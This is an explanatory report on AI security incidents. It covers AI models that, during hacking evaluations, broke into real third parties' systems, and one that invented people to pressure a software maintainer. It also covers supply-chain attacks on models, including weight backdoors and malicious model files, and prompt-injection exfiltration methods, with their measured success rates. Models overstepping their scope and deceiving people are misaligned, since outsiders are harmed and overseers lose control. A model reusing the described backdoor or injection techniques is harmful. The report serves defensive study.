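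Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found all three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. It told Irregular and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a fourth incident that the July review missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system and read one person's personal information. The review had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as severe. One of Irregular's environments had therefore been open to the internet for about six months before anyone noticed.

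Anthropic had been monitoring some high-risk tests live, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has not published the sample's size. A random sample of one run in ten would have had a 53% chance of missing all six runs that Anthropic reported in July.

### How two companies missed an open connection

Anthropic blamed both a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a "misconfiguration" that neither company knew about. A misconfiguration is a mistake in carrying out a design, while a misunderstanding suggests the two companies never agreed on the design.

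Some evidence supports the second. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites a source who said the AI companies and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, and described the tests as typically having internet access. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular describes the access as unintentional but also argues that controlled access is sometimes critical to a realistic test, because real attackers use the internet. If Irregular's engineers thought a connection was normal and Anthropic's thought there was none, neither side would have seen anything to fix.

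Adding a second organisation can make a check less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a company checks the network before 90% of tests when it knows it is solely responsible. Two companies that each checked this often, independently, would leave only 1% of tests unchecked. But if each expects the other to check and does so itself only half the time, they would leave 25% unchecked, compared with 10% for one company alone. This can happen without either company being especially careless.

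Other parts of the tests were also mismatched. The research model lost its target because the target machine was set to shut down after 24 hours, although the runs in these incidents lasted up to about 34 hours of active work. In the January incident, Claude accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working. Claude would probably not have attacked anyone if the open connection in Irregular's environment had been closed as intended or if Anthropic's exit command had worked. When Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with a penalty-free way to give up, the model took it every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

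Irregular attributes the problem to a single test scenario. Its engineers check that the names of fictional companies do not belong to real ones, but they missed a little-known web domain. This explains the attack on the company with the similar name, but not the other incidents. Anthropic's four incidents each involved a different scenario, and all had the connection in common.

Irregular points out that the incidents were hard to spot. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, and the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks by design. Irregular also typically has only 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation. But it runs thousands of simulations before a model's release. At a rate of one in 10,000, 5,000 simulations would have a 39% chance of including at least one incident.

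The mistake also affected Irregular's other customers. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had let a Meta model exploit a flaw in an outside service. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. Irregular told the developers in late July, but Google did not publicly confirm its incidents until 18 September, when the Wall Street Journal reported them. A single evaluator's environment had exposed outsiders to models from several of the largest AI companies, though each developer may have regarded Irregular as one supplier among many.

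### The people in neither threat model

Anthropic ran these tests on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. Irregular says it has no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems. So both companies had protected themselves and their customers, but everyone else relied mainly on the network configuration, which had failed.

Neither company has published its threat model for the tests, but their later statements suggest that outsiders were not included. Anthropic wrote that tests with only fictional targets may seem low-risk because "nothing inside them is real", and that it has to change how it models such threats. An analyst who believes that every target is fictional would see no reason to list outsiders as possible victims. Irregular wrote that most security tools protect an organisation from attack, and that few protect third parties from a capable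 AI model working inside an organisation.

The security company was a particularly remote victim, since Claude had not targeted it and did not know it existed. An analyst who had listed every organisation named in the test, and every real one with a similar name, would still have missed it.

Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. PyPI's automatic defences removed the malicious package, but by then 15 systems had run it. Irregular says the company with the similar name lacked several common protections, so better security might have helped. But none of these organisations knew about the tests, and without Anthropic's review they might never have learned that they had been attacked. The party affected in January did not find out until August at the earliest.

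### How the models reacted to real targets

The three models in Anthropic's July disclosure reacted differently to signs that they were attacking real systems. Anthropic later replayed parts of each run many times, sometimes changing the model's input.

| Model | Reaction during the test | Result of the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised that the company was real and continued | More evidence that the company was real made little difference, but an explicit ban on access stopped all further attacks |
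| Claude Mythos 5 | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation | Hints of reality made little difference, but an unambiguous statement stopped it from publishing the package as planned |
| Internal research model | Recognised a real company and stopped | It stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays |

Only the newest of the three models, the research model, stopped. Anthropic wrote in July that this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and different evidence.

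The warning was justified, because the research model may have been lucky. If it had a 5.5% chance of stopping in each set of ten actions, independent of the other sets, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, a model that did not stop early might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

Opus 4.7 seems to have misunderstood what it was allowed to do. In replays, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, but 75% of the time it also said it had permission to access the system. It usually assumed the company had an arrangement with the organisers. When researchers asked who had given permission, it always acknowledged that nobody had.

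Mythos 5 is more worrying. It needed an email account to publish its package, and it tried to find money for a phone number to register one, which is odd in a hacking exercise. Anthropic showed the results of its actions, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which rated 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the test, Mythos 5 had clearly acknowledged signs that the systems were real in about 1% of its actions.

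### The AI Security Institute's open connection

At almost the same time, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had a similar problem without any misunderstanding about the network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given its agents live internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters.

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. In the worst run, an agent proposed a harmful change to open-source software and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it.

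The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI's sandbox kept the agents away from the institute's other systems but did not protect people on the internet. On 28 July, general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and AISI stopped the tests within about an hour. By then, the activity had been going on for up to three days, because nobody had set up monitoring of the agents as they worked. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

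There is a good argument for testing with internet access, because a model that does poorly offline may be much more dangerous online. An offline test would protect outsiders while it ran, but it could lead a developer to release the model with safeguards that are too weak, which would expose many more people. But AISI had opened the connection so that agents could download tools, which does not require access to the whole internet. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. Even those controls need care, since OpenAI's agents got out through a server meant only for downloading software.

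AISI was closer to being a risk owner than Anthropic or Irregular, because it knew about the connection and could have closed it. It wrongly assumed that agents would not use the connection against people. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It also did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

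### Operational failure or bad behaviour

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Claude was told to break into systems, was falsely told that it was offline, and had no list of permitted targets. Such tests often include realistic details, so a convincing company website did not prove that the company existed. Claude also stuck to the assigned task, and it could not have harmed anyone outside the test if the connection had been closed.

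The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also places the problem in the "evaluation supply chain". Irregular goes further and sees nothing particularly notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, because most leading models could easily have broken into the company with the similar name. That is a reasonable point about capability, but it doesn't address whether a model carries on after realising that the company is real. Sabin reports that Google's model stopped once it realised this.

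In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now describes two faults in the models: biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in ways that justify what they are already doing, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

AISI's tests support the later view, because Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in those tests, which did not include the false statement about internet access. AISI is unsure to what extent the agents believed the scenario was fictional, and some of its prompts wrongly suggested that the task had no legitimate solution. But in some runs, agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task legitimately. In Anthropic's simulated version of such a task, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos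 5.1. The exact rates mean little, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right when they concluded that the setting was fake. But the setup alone does not explain the behaviour, because the models differed so much in the same test.

Both explanations fit the earlier formula, with A as the assumption that the test is cut off from the internet. Poor operations raised the probability that A would fail, and the models' behaviour raised the probability of harm once it had. Anthropic's prompt probably raised the second probability too, because it presented the false assumption to Claude as a fact. Fixing only the operations or only the models' behaviour leaves outsiders dependent on the other. Operations still deserve priority in tests of unreleased models, because a developer runs such tests partly to find out how a model behaves and so can't rely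 on good behaviour to make them safe.

A monitor can also make the same mistake as the model it checks. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, which checks transcripts after the fact, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic's new live monitors, built after the incidents to detect sandbox escapes, reliably caught the behaviour.

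### New rules, and METR's review

Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models with outside partners, then resumed them with new rules for those partners. Under these rules, sandboxes should have no internet access by default, and partners should first ask the model, under close supervision, to try to escape the sandbox. They should also confirm that each task has a solution. Prompts must list what is in and out of scope, and state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. A monitor given the scope should watch each run, end it if the model goes out of scope, and alert a person.

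These rules address nearly everything that went wrong. They also require someone to verify the sandbox before every test, but they do not specify whether Anthropic should confirm the result itself or take its partner's word for it. This matters because the original problem was that neither company had made sure. Irregular plans to document each test's setup and assumptions and agree on them with its customers, which should make misunderstandings about the network less likely. AISI is adding finer network controls and live monitoring, and will require a reason for any internet access.

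Anthropic has also engaged METR to investigate its four incidents. The initial agreement, for eight weeks with an option to extend, lets METR read transcripts from outside the incident period and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews, according to Abdullahi (2026). AISI wants METR to review its incident as well. METR also runs its own tests of AI agents, and reported in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during those tests (METR, 2026).

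METR had apparently not published its findings on Anthropic's incidents by early December. Its report could show what each company had believed about the connection, and why. But Anthropic mentions access only to its own employees, so METR may not hear Irregular's side of the misunderstanding.

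## Models, packages and datasets made by others

AI developers had chosen Irregular as a supplier and could contact it, but much of an AI product comes from people its maker has never dealt with.

Suppose the 200-person firm drops its vendor and builds the email assistant itself. It downloads a base model, a general-purpose model that another organisation has trained, from a hosting site such as Hugging Face. It adds an adapter, a small file of extra weights that fits the model to a task such as writing business letters, and tunes the result on a public dataset. Code libraries load the model and pass requests to it. A connector, a program that lets a model use another service, gives it access to the mailbox. Third parties supply all of these components, and they vouch for less than a buyer might assume.

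| Component | What the supplier can usually show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Benchmark scores and a digital fingerprint of the released file | How the model behaves in situations nobody tested |
| Adapter | Which base model it fits | Whether it adds anything besides the advertised skill |
| Dataset | Where the data came from, and the licence | Whether someone tampered with those sources first |
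| Code library | Public source code and a version number | Whether the downloadable package matches that code |
| Hosting site | The result of an automatic scan | Anything the scan does not look for |
| Connector | Which services it can reach | Whether the text it fetches contains instructions |

Google's *Risks*, a guide to the dangers facing AI systems, assigns each danger to whoever can reduce it: the "creator" who trains a model, the "consumer" who builds a product on it, or both. Insecure plugins and libraries fall to the consumer alone, as do harmful actions by an agent, while poisoned training data and tampering with a model's weights fall to the creator alone. This is sensible if the creator is honest, since the consumer never sees the training data. But if the creator is the attacker, nobody else is responsible for finding the poison, and the consumer can only limit what the model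 can do.

### How a model file can run code

A model file needs to contain little more than the weights and a description of how they fit together. Formats such as Safetensors and GGUF store only this kind of data. Pickle, an older Python format, stores a series of steps for rebuilding the model, which can include running other functions on the computer. If an attacker hides a harmful step in the file, that step runs as soon as the victim loads the model.

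*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found Pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), including repositories published by OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of these files. It had labelled only 21 "unsafe" but 2,998 "caution", and users probably learn to ignore a warning that appears on a third of files.

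The scanners flag some harmless models and miss some malicious ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, but its developers also put together the benchmark. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes uploading one malicious file to Hugging Face with several different file extensions. PickleScan caught it with some extensions and labelled it "not a pickle" with others.

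A scanner may also fail to reach a verdict. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) ran three scanners on 135 sets of artificial files, 70 of them malicious. ModelScan was right every time it gave a verdict, but it gave one for only 67 sets and failed to finish scanning 48 of the malicious ones. ModelAudit caught all 70 malicious sets but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. If a firm's download script treats "scan not finished" the same as "no threat found", it would let through the 48 malicious sets that ModelScan didn't finish.

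A stricter approach is to control what a file may do while it loads. *PickleBall* (2025) presents a loader that blocked every malicious model in its test, while ModelScan missed 9 of 84. However, Qin and colleagues note that the loader also refused 51 of 252 harmless models. The firm would probably do better to accept only data-only formats. Going by the Hugging Face survey, it would then lose access to at most one popular repository in ten.

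### Behaviour hidden in the weights

A model in a safe file format can still carry a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, called a trigger, is present. An attacker can create one by training the model on examples that contain the trigger. This kind of backdoor is stored in the model's numerical weights, so file scanners that look for executable code don't detect it.

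In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) measured how hard such a backdoor is to detect. They trained two small open models from the Qwen3 family to carry out software tasks by running commands. The backdoor activated when the system clock showed the year 2026. The models did only what the user asked in earlier years, but in 2026 they also ran a command that uploaded the user's credentials.

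The researchers made six versions and tested each on the same 1,000 requests with and without the trigger. Every version ran the upload on at least 99.6% of the triggered requests and at most 0.6% of the others. None of the replies to users in this test mentioned the upload. An unmodified model, shown the same upload in its history, mentioned it in over 90% of its replies. A company that evaluated one of these models in December 2025 would have seen a competent assistant, and the thefts would have begun on January 1, 2026.

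Standard tests did not expose the backdoor. Across 18 benchmarks, the larger model's average stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the original's. The smaller model lost about six points, but a buyer could easily attribute that to ordinary fine-tuning. Pallakonda and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which hidden behaviour persisted through safety training. A firm therefore cannot count on removing a backdoor by training the model further.

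Checking the model's actions worked much better. A monitor that examined each command before it ran caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands, or about 17 a day for an agent that runs 1,000 a day. Every upload in the test was the same command, so it is unclear how the monitor would do against an attacker who varied the command. Two other methods detected the backdoor, but one requires the weights and the other requires training a clean model for comparison, which a hosting site could do but the 200-person firm probably could not.

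Scanners that look for backdoors in the weights themselves are less mature. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, made a model produce a chosen word on cue by changing about 0.0002% of its parameters. On eight ordinary prompts, the model's highest-ranked next word stayed the same at every step. The accompanying scanner identified four of five tampered models, but it rated the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". It might help investigate a model already under suspicion, but it did not clear any model for use. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes groundwork for a practical scanner, and *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) presents one for adapters that works without running the model.

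### The fake privacy filter

Attackers can also use simpler methods. In May 2026, an account named Open-OSS offered what looked like OpenAI's Privacy Filter model on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the description copied OpenAI's almost word for word, but included instructions to download the repository and run a script.

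On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord accounts. The name of the function that fetched it suggested that it checked the files' integrity. The function got its instructions from another website, so the attacker could change the malware without touching the repository. A scan of the weights would have found nothing wrong, because the malicious code was in a script stored beside them.

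The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 recorded downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, says these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. There is no public count of victims, and the download figure is a poor guide to how many there were.

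The people who ran the script had trusted OpenAI's name, which anyone can put on a repository, and a popularity ranking that the attacker had apparently manipulated. They bore the harm, since the malware stole their passwords and money. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. The same attacker had probably been active for a while, because HiddenLayer found six more repositories, uploaded 13 days earlier, with a nearly identical script.

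### Forty minutes of LiteLLM

The poisoned versions of LiteLLM, the library behind the breach at Mercor, appeared in the project's own PyPI package rather than in a lookalike. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) dates them to 24 March and says they were available for about 40 minutes. The poisoned versions searched computers for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys, and sent what they found to the attackers.

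Programmers can download popular software thousands of times in 40 minutes. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, cites an estimate that programmers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day. Every million downloads a day is about 28,000 in 40 minutes, although many of those would have been of older versions.

LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that it ran when building its software. Like the package server in OpenAI's sandbox, Trivy was a supporting tool that ran close to things worth stealing. LiteLLM had trusted Trivy, Mercor had trusted LiteLLM, and several AI companies had trusted Mercor. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, and that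 a class action lawsuit affects more than 40,000 people. Those people had no say in which library Mercor used. According to Nolan, reports that customers' secret projects leaked are unconfirmed. It was also unclear how the extortion group Lapsus$ had obtained Mercor's data.

Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because the image pins its dependencies, specifying exact versions instead of taking the newest. Companies that did not pin were exposed even if they had never heard of LiteLLM, because other AI packages install it automatically. Reading the public source code would not have helped, because the attackers uploaded their packages directly without changing that code.

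The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that hackers linked to North Korea inserted a malicious package into 131 Mastra frameworks, which programmers use to build AI agents.

### Customer data at Mixpanel

A supplier can also expose people's data without supplying any part of the AI. OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study how people used its website for developers. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) reports that Mixpanel discovered an intruder on 9 November 2025 and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. The intruder had taken names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, but no chats, passwords or payment details. OpenAI announced the breach on 26 November, and in December clarified that it affected a limited number of ChatGPT users as well as developers.

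"This was not a breach of OpenAI's systems", OpenAI wrote. That is accurate, but it matters little to customers who may now receive convincing fake emails from "OpenAI". They had given their details to OpenAI, which treated Mixpanel as a safe place to send them. The incident counts as an OpenAI breach if the trust boundary is drawn around its customers' data, but not if it is drawn around its own servers.

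OpenAI dropped Mixpanel, expanded its reviews of other vendors and told customers to watch for suspicious messages. It could also have limited the harm beforehand by withholding users' names and email addresses from Mixpanel, since measuring how people use a website does not obviously require them.

### Lists and signatures

Several proposed remedies would tell a buyer what a component is and where it came from. An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software in a product. A digital signature lets anyone check that a file has not changed since the holder of a secret key signed it. A provenance record gives a component's history, such as which base model and data its makers used.

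On 24 March, a company with a bill of materials could have looked up LiteLLM in it instead of searching every machine, but that would not have prevented the theft. A signature could have exposed the fake Privacy Filter to anyone who checked for OpenAI's key. It could also have exposed the poisoned LiteLLM packages, unless the attackers had stolen the signing key too. LiteLLM has since started signing its container images, although the attack did not affect its official image.

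The signing process may itself depend on outside software. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that on 31 March 2026, the automated process that signs the company's Mac applications downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a code library. That process had access to the certificate that identifies an application as OpenAI's. OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway and asked Mac users to update their OpenAI applications by 8 May.

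OpenAI traced the problem to two settings. The process used a label that can be moved to a new version, instead of a fixed label, and it accepted new releases without waiting. A one-day wait would also have kept out the poisoned LiteLLM versions. But waiting delays urgent security fixes too, so a company needs a way to make exceptions.

A more basic limit of signatures is that they establish origin but not behaviour. Das (2026) built a 136-kilobyte backdoor for a Cisco model used in security work, and argues that no provenance check now in use can detect it. In the *SilentCall* scenario, the publisher is the attacker, so the publisher's signature on the model would be valid.

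### What AIRS covers

In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that their first bill of materials, a long form describing a model and its data, was insufficient. They could not tell from the completed form whether the model was secure, many answers relied on publishers' unverifiable statements, and filling it in by hand took too much work.

The AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) Framework has 41 fields and relies on evidence that software can collect, such as file fingerprints and test logs. In a trial on an open model from OpenAI, it blocked a file in an unsafe format and detected another in which a single byte had changed. Its tests of behaviour were weaker. In a trial with 30 items, a probe for contaminated training data scored 0.646, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only eight of the 41 fields are compulsory, and all eight concern the model's identity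 and packaging. A search for backdoors is recommended but not required.

AIRS covers the model but leaves out tools, connectors, agents and the document stores the model may search. Nathanson and colleagues write that this makes the analysis easier to carry out and verify but "under-approximates end-to-end risk". The exclusion is good in that they state it in the abstract, where a busy reader will find it, and give a reason that can be checked.

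For the email assistant, a clean AIRS result would mean that the firm has the file the publisher released and that loading it is unlikely to run hidden code. The firm can easily repeat the check for each new version. But the result would not cover a poisoned copy of LiteLLM, a leak at an analytics company or instructions in a stranger's email. It would also offer limited protection against a backdoor like the one in *SilentCall*, which does its damage through tools. The monitor caught that backdoor by watching tool use, which AIRS does not check.

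The excluded risks also need an owner. Under Google's division of responsibilities, the firm that builds the product is responsible for connectors and agents' actions. If the firm's managers see only that the model passed, they may not realise that they are still responsible for these.

### When trusting a supplier is reasonable

No company can inspect everything it uses, and a small firm may be safer relying on a large supplier's checks than on its own. But the evidence it relies on should match the way the component could fail. A signature is good evidence that a component came from its stated publisher, and a benchmark is good evidence of ordinary competence, but download counts are evidence of very little. After the March attack, LiteLLM's staff checked the previous 20 versions and found no sign of compromise, and LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) adds that an outside company,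 Veria Labs, reviewed them independently. These reviews are a good reason to trust those 20 versions, but they don't cover later releases.

The more a component can access, the more evidence a firm needs that it is safe. A backdoored model that sorts letters on a computer with no network connection can do little harm. If the same model has the firm's passwords and can run commands, the firm needs either far better evidence or a check on each action. No test can yet reliably show that a model's weights are free of backdoors, so checking its actions is more realistic.

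The firm could therefore limit downloads to data-only formats from accounts it has confirmed, pin its versions, and give the assistant its own login with few permissions. It should also ask suppliers how soon they would report a breach. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data 16 days after discovering the intruder, and a customer can ask for a shorter deadline in the contract.

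## Attacks left to customers and users

Even if the 200-person firm has vetted every component of its email assistant and no poisoned package or backdoored model remains, a stranger can send an email containing an instruction that the assistant may obey. This attack, called prompt injection, requires no stolen password or flaw in the code, and it also works through web pages, shared documents and calendar entries. The user is the victim here, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user attacks the model's restrictions.

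Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into web forms. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the text could not run as a command. Language models have no such separation. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explains that conversation and instructions reach a model as a single stream, and that developers optimise models to be helpful and compliant. Developers can label outside text as untrusted and train a model to ignore commands in it, but this only makes the model less likely to obey them. The assistant also cannot ignore every request in an email, because "please send me the March invoice" is a normal thing for a customer to write.

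Agents that use a web browser are especially exposed to prompt injection. Anthropic points out that any page, advertisement or embedded document may carry an instruction, and that the agent can then click, fill in forms or download files. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Success rates in 2026

Developers have nevertheless made these attacks much harder. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) and from VentureBeat's and The Decoder's reports on Anthropic's system cards. Gray Swan is a security company that tests models for several developers.

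| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, safeguards off, per attempt | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, safeguards on, per attempt | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts, safeguards on | 8.5% |
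| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker, per query | 0.21% |

The two companies may have run Gray Swan's test with different settings, so the 2.0% and 8.5% figures are not strictly comparable. Even at 0.21% per query, an attacker who sent one email to each of 1,000 firms using the model would expect about two successes. OpenAI's automated attacks are probably stronger than most real ones, but an attacker can send far more than 1,000 emails. Microsoft warns that an event that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global product.

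An attack success rate of zero applies only to the attacks tested. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent in which no attack succeeded in 720 runs. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that product, and it succeeded 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on the leading models of every provider, including Google's Gemini 4. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to emphasize them, but one working attack is enough to show that a model is not immune.

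### How the responsibility is divided

Some attacks will get through, so someone has to limit what they can do. *AI Security Overview*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, divides this work according to how a business gets its model. A business that uses a vendor's hosted model still has to secure its own prompts, the data it retrieves, its tools' permissions, output handling and monitoring. If it runs a downloaded model itself, as the 200-person firm did after dropping its vendor, it also has to handle isolation, updates and the integrity of the model file.

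In the risk map of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), Google divides responsibility for 15 risks between a model's creator and its "consumer", the business that builds on it. Google assigns four risks to the creator alone, five to the consumer alone and six, including prompt injection, to both. The creator can train the model against attacks, and either party can filter the model's inputs and outputs.

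Google leaves an agent's "rogue actions" to the consumer, who can restrict the agent's permissions, check its output and give the user control over it. But OpenAI's results suggest that the model's creator can also do a lot to reduce them. In simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as a data leak or an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of cases. GPT-6 Astra did so in 3.4%, with only the model changed. A business that took Google's division of responsibility literally might not think to ask its supplier for such figures.

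Google may divide responsibility this way because permissions limit the damage however the model behaves, and only the business can set them. That is a good reason to give the business a duty, but it doesn't justify leaving the creator without one.

The map does not include the people who use the product, so it assigns them no formal duty. But one of the controls for rogue actions is the user's control over the agent, which works only if the user exercises it.

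### What bug bounties pay for

Companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. The rules show which attacks a company considers its responsibility. They change often, so the table gives their dates.

| Programme | Pays for | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety bounty of March 2026 | Injections that make a user's agent do harm or leak data, if they work at least half the time | Jailbreaks, outside occasional private campaigns |
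| Google, AI bounty of October 2025 | Injections that cause harmful actions or leak private data | Jailbreaks and other problems with what a model says |
| Microsoft, AI bounty rules of 2023 | Injections that affect another user's security | Injections that affect only the attacker |
| Anthropic, jailbreak bounty of 2025 | Universal jailbreaks of its weapons filters | Jailbreaks that work only on isolated questions |

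When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, it excluded model safety problems because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google similarly argues that fixing what a model says takes long-term work on patterns across many reports, and that feedback inside the product is more useful for this work than a bounty. Microsoft sets its scope by the usual practice in computer security, where a flaw matters if it lets one person harm another. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because they could help someone through a whole weapons project.

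OpenAI's reason is convincing for jailbreaks, since there are endless ways to phrase a request and blocking one leaves the others. It is much weaker for an injection that leaks data, because the data has to leave by some route, which a company can close. The newer rules mostly reflect this difference. OpenAI's requirement that an attack work half the time spares its staff from investigating results they cannot reproduce. But it also excludes an attack that works one time in ten, which would succeed against about 100 people if sent to 1,000.

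### Two reports that companies first turned away

In May 2024 Rehberger reported that text in a document or web page could plant false entries in ChatGPT's memory, a feature that carries information about the user from one conversation to the next. OpenAI closed the report, classifying the problem as a safety issue rather than a security issue. Rehberger then demonstrated a planted memory that made the ChatGPT application for Mac send everything the user typed and ChatGPT's answers to a server he controlled. OpenAI blocked this way of sending out data in September 2024, but outside text could still plant memories.

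The second case involved Anthropic's Claude, which by October 2025 could run code in a sandbox. By default, the sandbox could reach only a short list of sites, mostly for installing packages, but the list included Anthropic's own API. Rehberger showed that an instruction hidden in a document could make Claude send a user's files through the API to an attacker's Anthropic account. As with OpenAI's package server, the attack used a connection that the company had opened for another purpose. Anthropic's documentation had warned that data might leak, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did something unexpected.

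Rehberger reported this on 25 October, and Anthropic closed the report within about an hour as a model safety issue that was out of scope. Five days later it told him that such leaks were in scope and that it had closed the report by mistake. The route was still open more than two months later, in January 2026, when PromptArmor used it to take files from Cowork, an agent that Anthropic had just released for people who do not program.

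In both cases, someone classified the report by where the attack began, in the model's response to a piece of text, although the harm came from the connection that let the data out. That connection is ordinary software and can be fixed, even if a model's tendency to follow instructions from untrusted sources may well be impossible to fix within a bounty programme.

### Private mail, web pages and a way out

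The blogger Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". The firm's email assistant already reads private mail and strangers' messages, but an employee must approve each draft before anything is sent. If the firm also let the assistant open web pages, so that staff could ask it to check a supplier's prices, it could send data out without that approval.

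One such page contains hidden instructions for the assistant to find the latest contract and open a web address with the contract's contents written into it. When the assistant requests that address, whoever runs the site receives the contents. The assistant never drafts an email, so no employee sees a request for approval.

The model's developer has trained it to resist injections and expects the business to limit what it can reach. The business has read that attacks succeed 0.5% of the time, considers this close to safe, and expects employees to catch the rest when they review drafts. The employee assumes the firm would not hand out a tool that can leak contracts. Microsoft lists assuming that safeguards exist where they do not as a common kind of accidental misuse. All three expectations are understandable, but none covers the web address.

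As an invented example, suppose the firm's assistants read 10,000 messages and pages a day, and ten of these contain a competent injection. If 0.5% of the injections succeed, the firm suffers one successful attack every 20 working days, or about 12 a year. Suppose also that half of the successful attacks try to leak data by email and half through a web address, and that employees catch nine out of ten of the suspicious email drafts. About seven leaks a year would still get through, six of them by web address. More careful employees could prevent at most one of the seven. A list of approved sites would stop nearly all of the other six, if none of the approved sites passes data on to strangers.

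### What a user can be expected to do

In this example only the firm can write the list, because it knows which sites its staff need. The best argument for making the deploying business responsible is that it knows the setting and controls the permissions, while a developer with millions of customers cannot judge what each assistant should be allowed to do.

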